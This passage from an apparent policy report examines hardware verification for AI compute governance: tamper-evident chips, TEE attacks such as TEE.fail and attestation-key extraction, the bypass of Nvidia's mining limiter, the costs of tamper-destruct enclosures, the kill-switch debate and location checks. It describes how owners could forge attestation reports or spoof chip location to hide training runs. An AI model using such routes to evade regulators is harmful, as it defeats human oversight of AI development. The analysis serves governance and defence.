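Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. TEEs received a low rating partly because Nvidia's protection covered only single accelerators. Blackwell's encrypted links reduce that problem within a server, but a large training run uses many servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated TEEs slightly more favorably, as medium in feasibility and one to four years away, but called their resistance to attack unclear.

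Ansari recommends aiming for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of absolute protection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident. In their scheme, chips sign records of their work, and secure boot ensures that they run software that cannot leave anything out of those records. If an owner could bypass secure boot's signature check with a brief voltage fault and leave no trace, the records might look complete while omitting a secret training run. If tampering leaves evidence, inspectors who examine a random sample of chips have a good chance of catching an owner who has altered many.

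Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. Inspectors who check 50 chips at random have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of missing every altered one. If the owner has altered only ten, the inspectors will miss them about 95% of the time, but ten chips are too few to train a large model.

### A limiter that its own maker removed

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card that roughly halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining, the calculations that then earned people cryptocurrency. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers. It said the card's chip, its firmware and the driver software on the computer authenticated one another so that nobody could remove the limit.

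About a month later, Nvidia published a test driver that contained internal development code and switched the limiter off on some systems. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The authentication had worked correctly, since the driver was genuine, but the limiter also depended on Nvidia never signing a driver that switched it off. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that sells mining services, released software that restored full mining speed on most of the restricted cards.

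A licence that only switches a chip on or off avoids part of this problem. Petrie expects licensing firmware to be simpler than the mining limiter, which had to detect one kind of calculation among many. But it would be just as vulnerable to a mistaken release. If the manufacturer signs one version without the licence check, and the chip's rollback counter still permits that version, every owner can install it.

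### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory modules with equipment that cost less than $1,000. This requires physical access to the server, which the owner always has.

The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats or changes without reading the data. These patterns can reveal a secret key while a program computes with it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to this repetition. An older Intel design changed the encryption at every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

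A server's owner is not supposed to be able to obtain the keys that sign its attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the key used to authenticate those reports on servers with TDX, Intel's current TEE for virtual machines. An attacker with that key can forge a report that approved software is running in a protected environment. Nvidia's system for accelerators relies partly on the main processor's report, and the researchers showed they could make an unprotected AI workload appear protected. They also bypassed a defence that AMD had added to its own TEE.

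A forged report could hide an entire training run from the warehouse company's regulator. Reports signed with an accelerator's own key may still be genuine, but they prove little if the owner can pair them with a false account of the software that controls the accelerator.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and Nvidia pointed to physical controls in data centres. This answer is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards and worries about hackers, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the guards work for the owner. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they look after, which has the same limitation. It adds that a remedy would require changes inside the processor and is unlikely to come soon.

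*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, from May 2026, describes a newer attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. The researchers used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The fuses kept the secret unchanged, but weak access control in the circuit that manages them let the researchers read it. AMD derives the keys for attestation reports from this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can claim to run the latest firmware while using an old, vulnerable version.

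These results don't show that every accelerator is equally weak. Baker and colleagues note that the security of some products, such as iPhones, has improved. But they also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, all discovered in 2024. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A regulator should therefore treat an accelerator's report as one piece of evidence and compare it with electricity records, inspections and accounts from staff.

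### What false alarms cost

An enclosure that destroys the chip inside must almost never do so by mistake. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators and each enclosure triggers wrongly once a century. The expected number of false alarms is

100,000 / 100 = 1,000 a year, or about 2.7 a day.

If each false trigger destroys a $30,000 chip, the owner loses 1% of its chips a year, worth $30 million. The interruptions may cost more. Many training runs keep thousands of chips in step, so one failure can send all of them back to the last saved state. If each restart takes 20 minutes, the cluster loses about 55 minutes a day, or 3.8% of its time. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it. Keeping the lost time to 1% would require each enclosure to trigger falsely no more than about once in 380 years.

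Larger enclosures would make interruptions less frequent. With 72 accelerators in each, the data centre would need 1,389 enclosures, and at one false alarm per enclosure per century it would have one about every 26 days. But each alarm would destroy 72 chips, so the data centre would still lose about 1,000 a year. A single faulty accelerator could also force the owner to open or abandon the whole enclosure.

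Adding sensors can increase false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one. If five independent sensors each give one false alarm a century, the 100,000 single-chip enclosures would produce almost 14 a day. Requiring two sensors to agree would eliminate most of these, but an attacker could then prevent the response by disabling four of the five. A better compromise may be to pause the chip until an inspector arrives if one sensor is triggered, and destroy it if two are.

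### The argument over kill switches

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 accelerator, while some US politicians wanted chips that could report their location. Reber argued that a built-in control that works without the owner's consent is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. He distinguished such controls from software for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the user can switch off.

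He also cited the Clipper chip, a US government design from the 1990s that gave agencies access to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues draw on the same case, in which privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept the chips from wide use. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that another government could disable.

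Advocates of hardware limits reply that their designs need not be secret or give one party control. Petrie and colleagues want every part of flexHEG to be open to inspection, and would require several major states to approve new rules. They also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Another option is hardware that can verify claims but not stop anything. Baker and colleagues describe licensing in which the country that owns the chips approves its own licences, and the other side can see but not veto the approvals.

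Nvidia's objection is strongest against a command that can stop chips immediately, which offline licensing doesn't have. Someone who steals the regulator's key can issue extra licences. This weakens the limit but does not by itself stop any honest owner's chips, provided the licence number can't jump too far. The greater danger is that the regulator stops signing licences because of an attack, a political dispute or a simple failure. With 11.6-day licences, every chip would then stop within two weeks unless its owner had spare licences. A three-month reserve would protect hospitals and other users from such a failure, but it would also let a company that breaks the rules keep training for three months.

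Nvidia already has some of the power it warns against, since it signs the firmware its chips will accept. Someone who stole that signing key might be able to disable chips that install a malicious update. Owners can protect themselves by delaying updates, but they couldn't do this if updates were compulsory every three months. A built-in limit is therefore easier to justify if owners can inspect an update before they have to install it.

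### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the US Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House of Representatives. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, starting 180 days after the law took effect. Exporters would have to report evidence that chips had been diverted or tampered with. The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms, but would not itself require an off-switch. Both versions went to committee, and their status and wording may have changed since.

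A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a signed message from a server at a known place. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because even light could not travel farther and back in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running several dozen such servers for several years would cost less than $1 million, and rates the software version as near-term.

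Slow connections make the chip seem farther away, so an honest owner may fail the check. To make the chip seem closer, a dishonest owner needs something nearer to the server to answer in its place, because signals can't travel faster than light. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who extracts the chip's private key can load it into another device in a permitted country and let that device reply.
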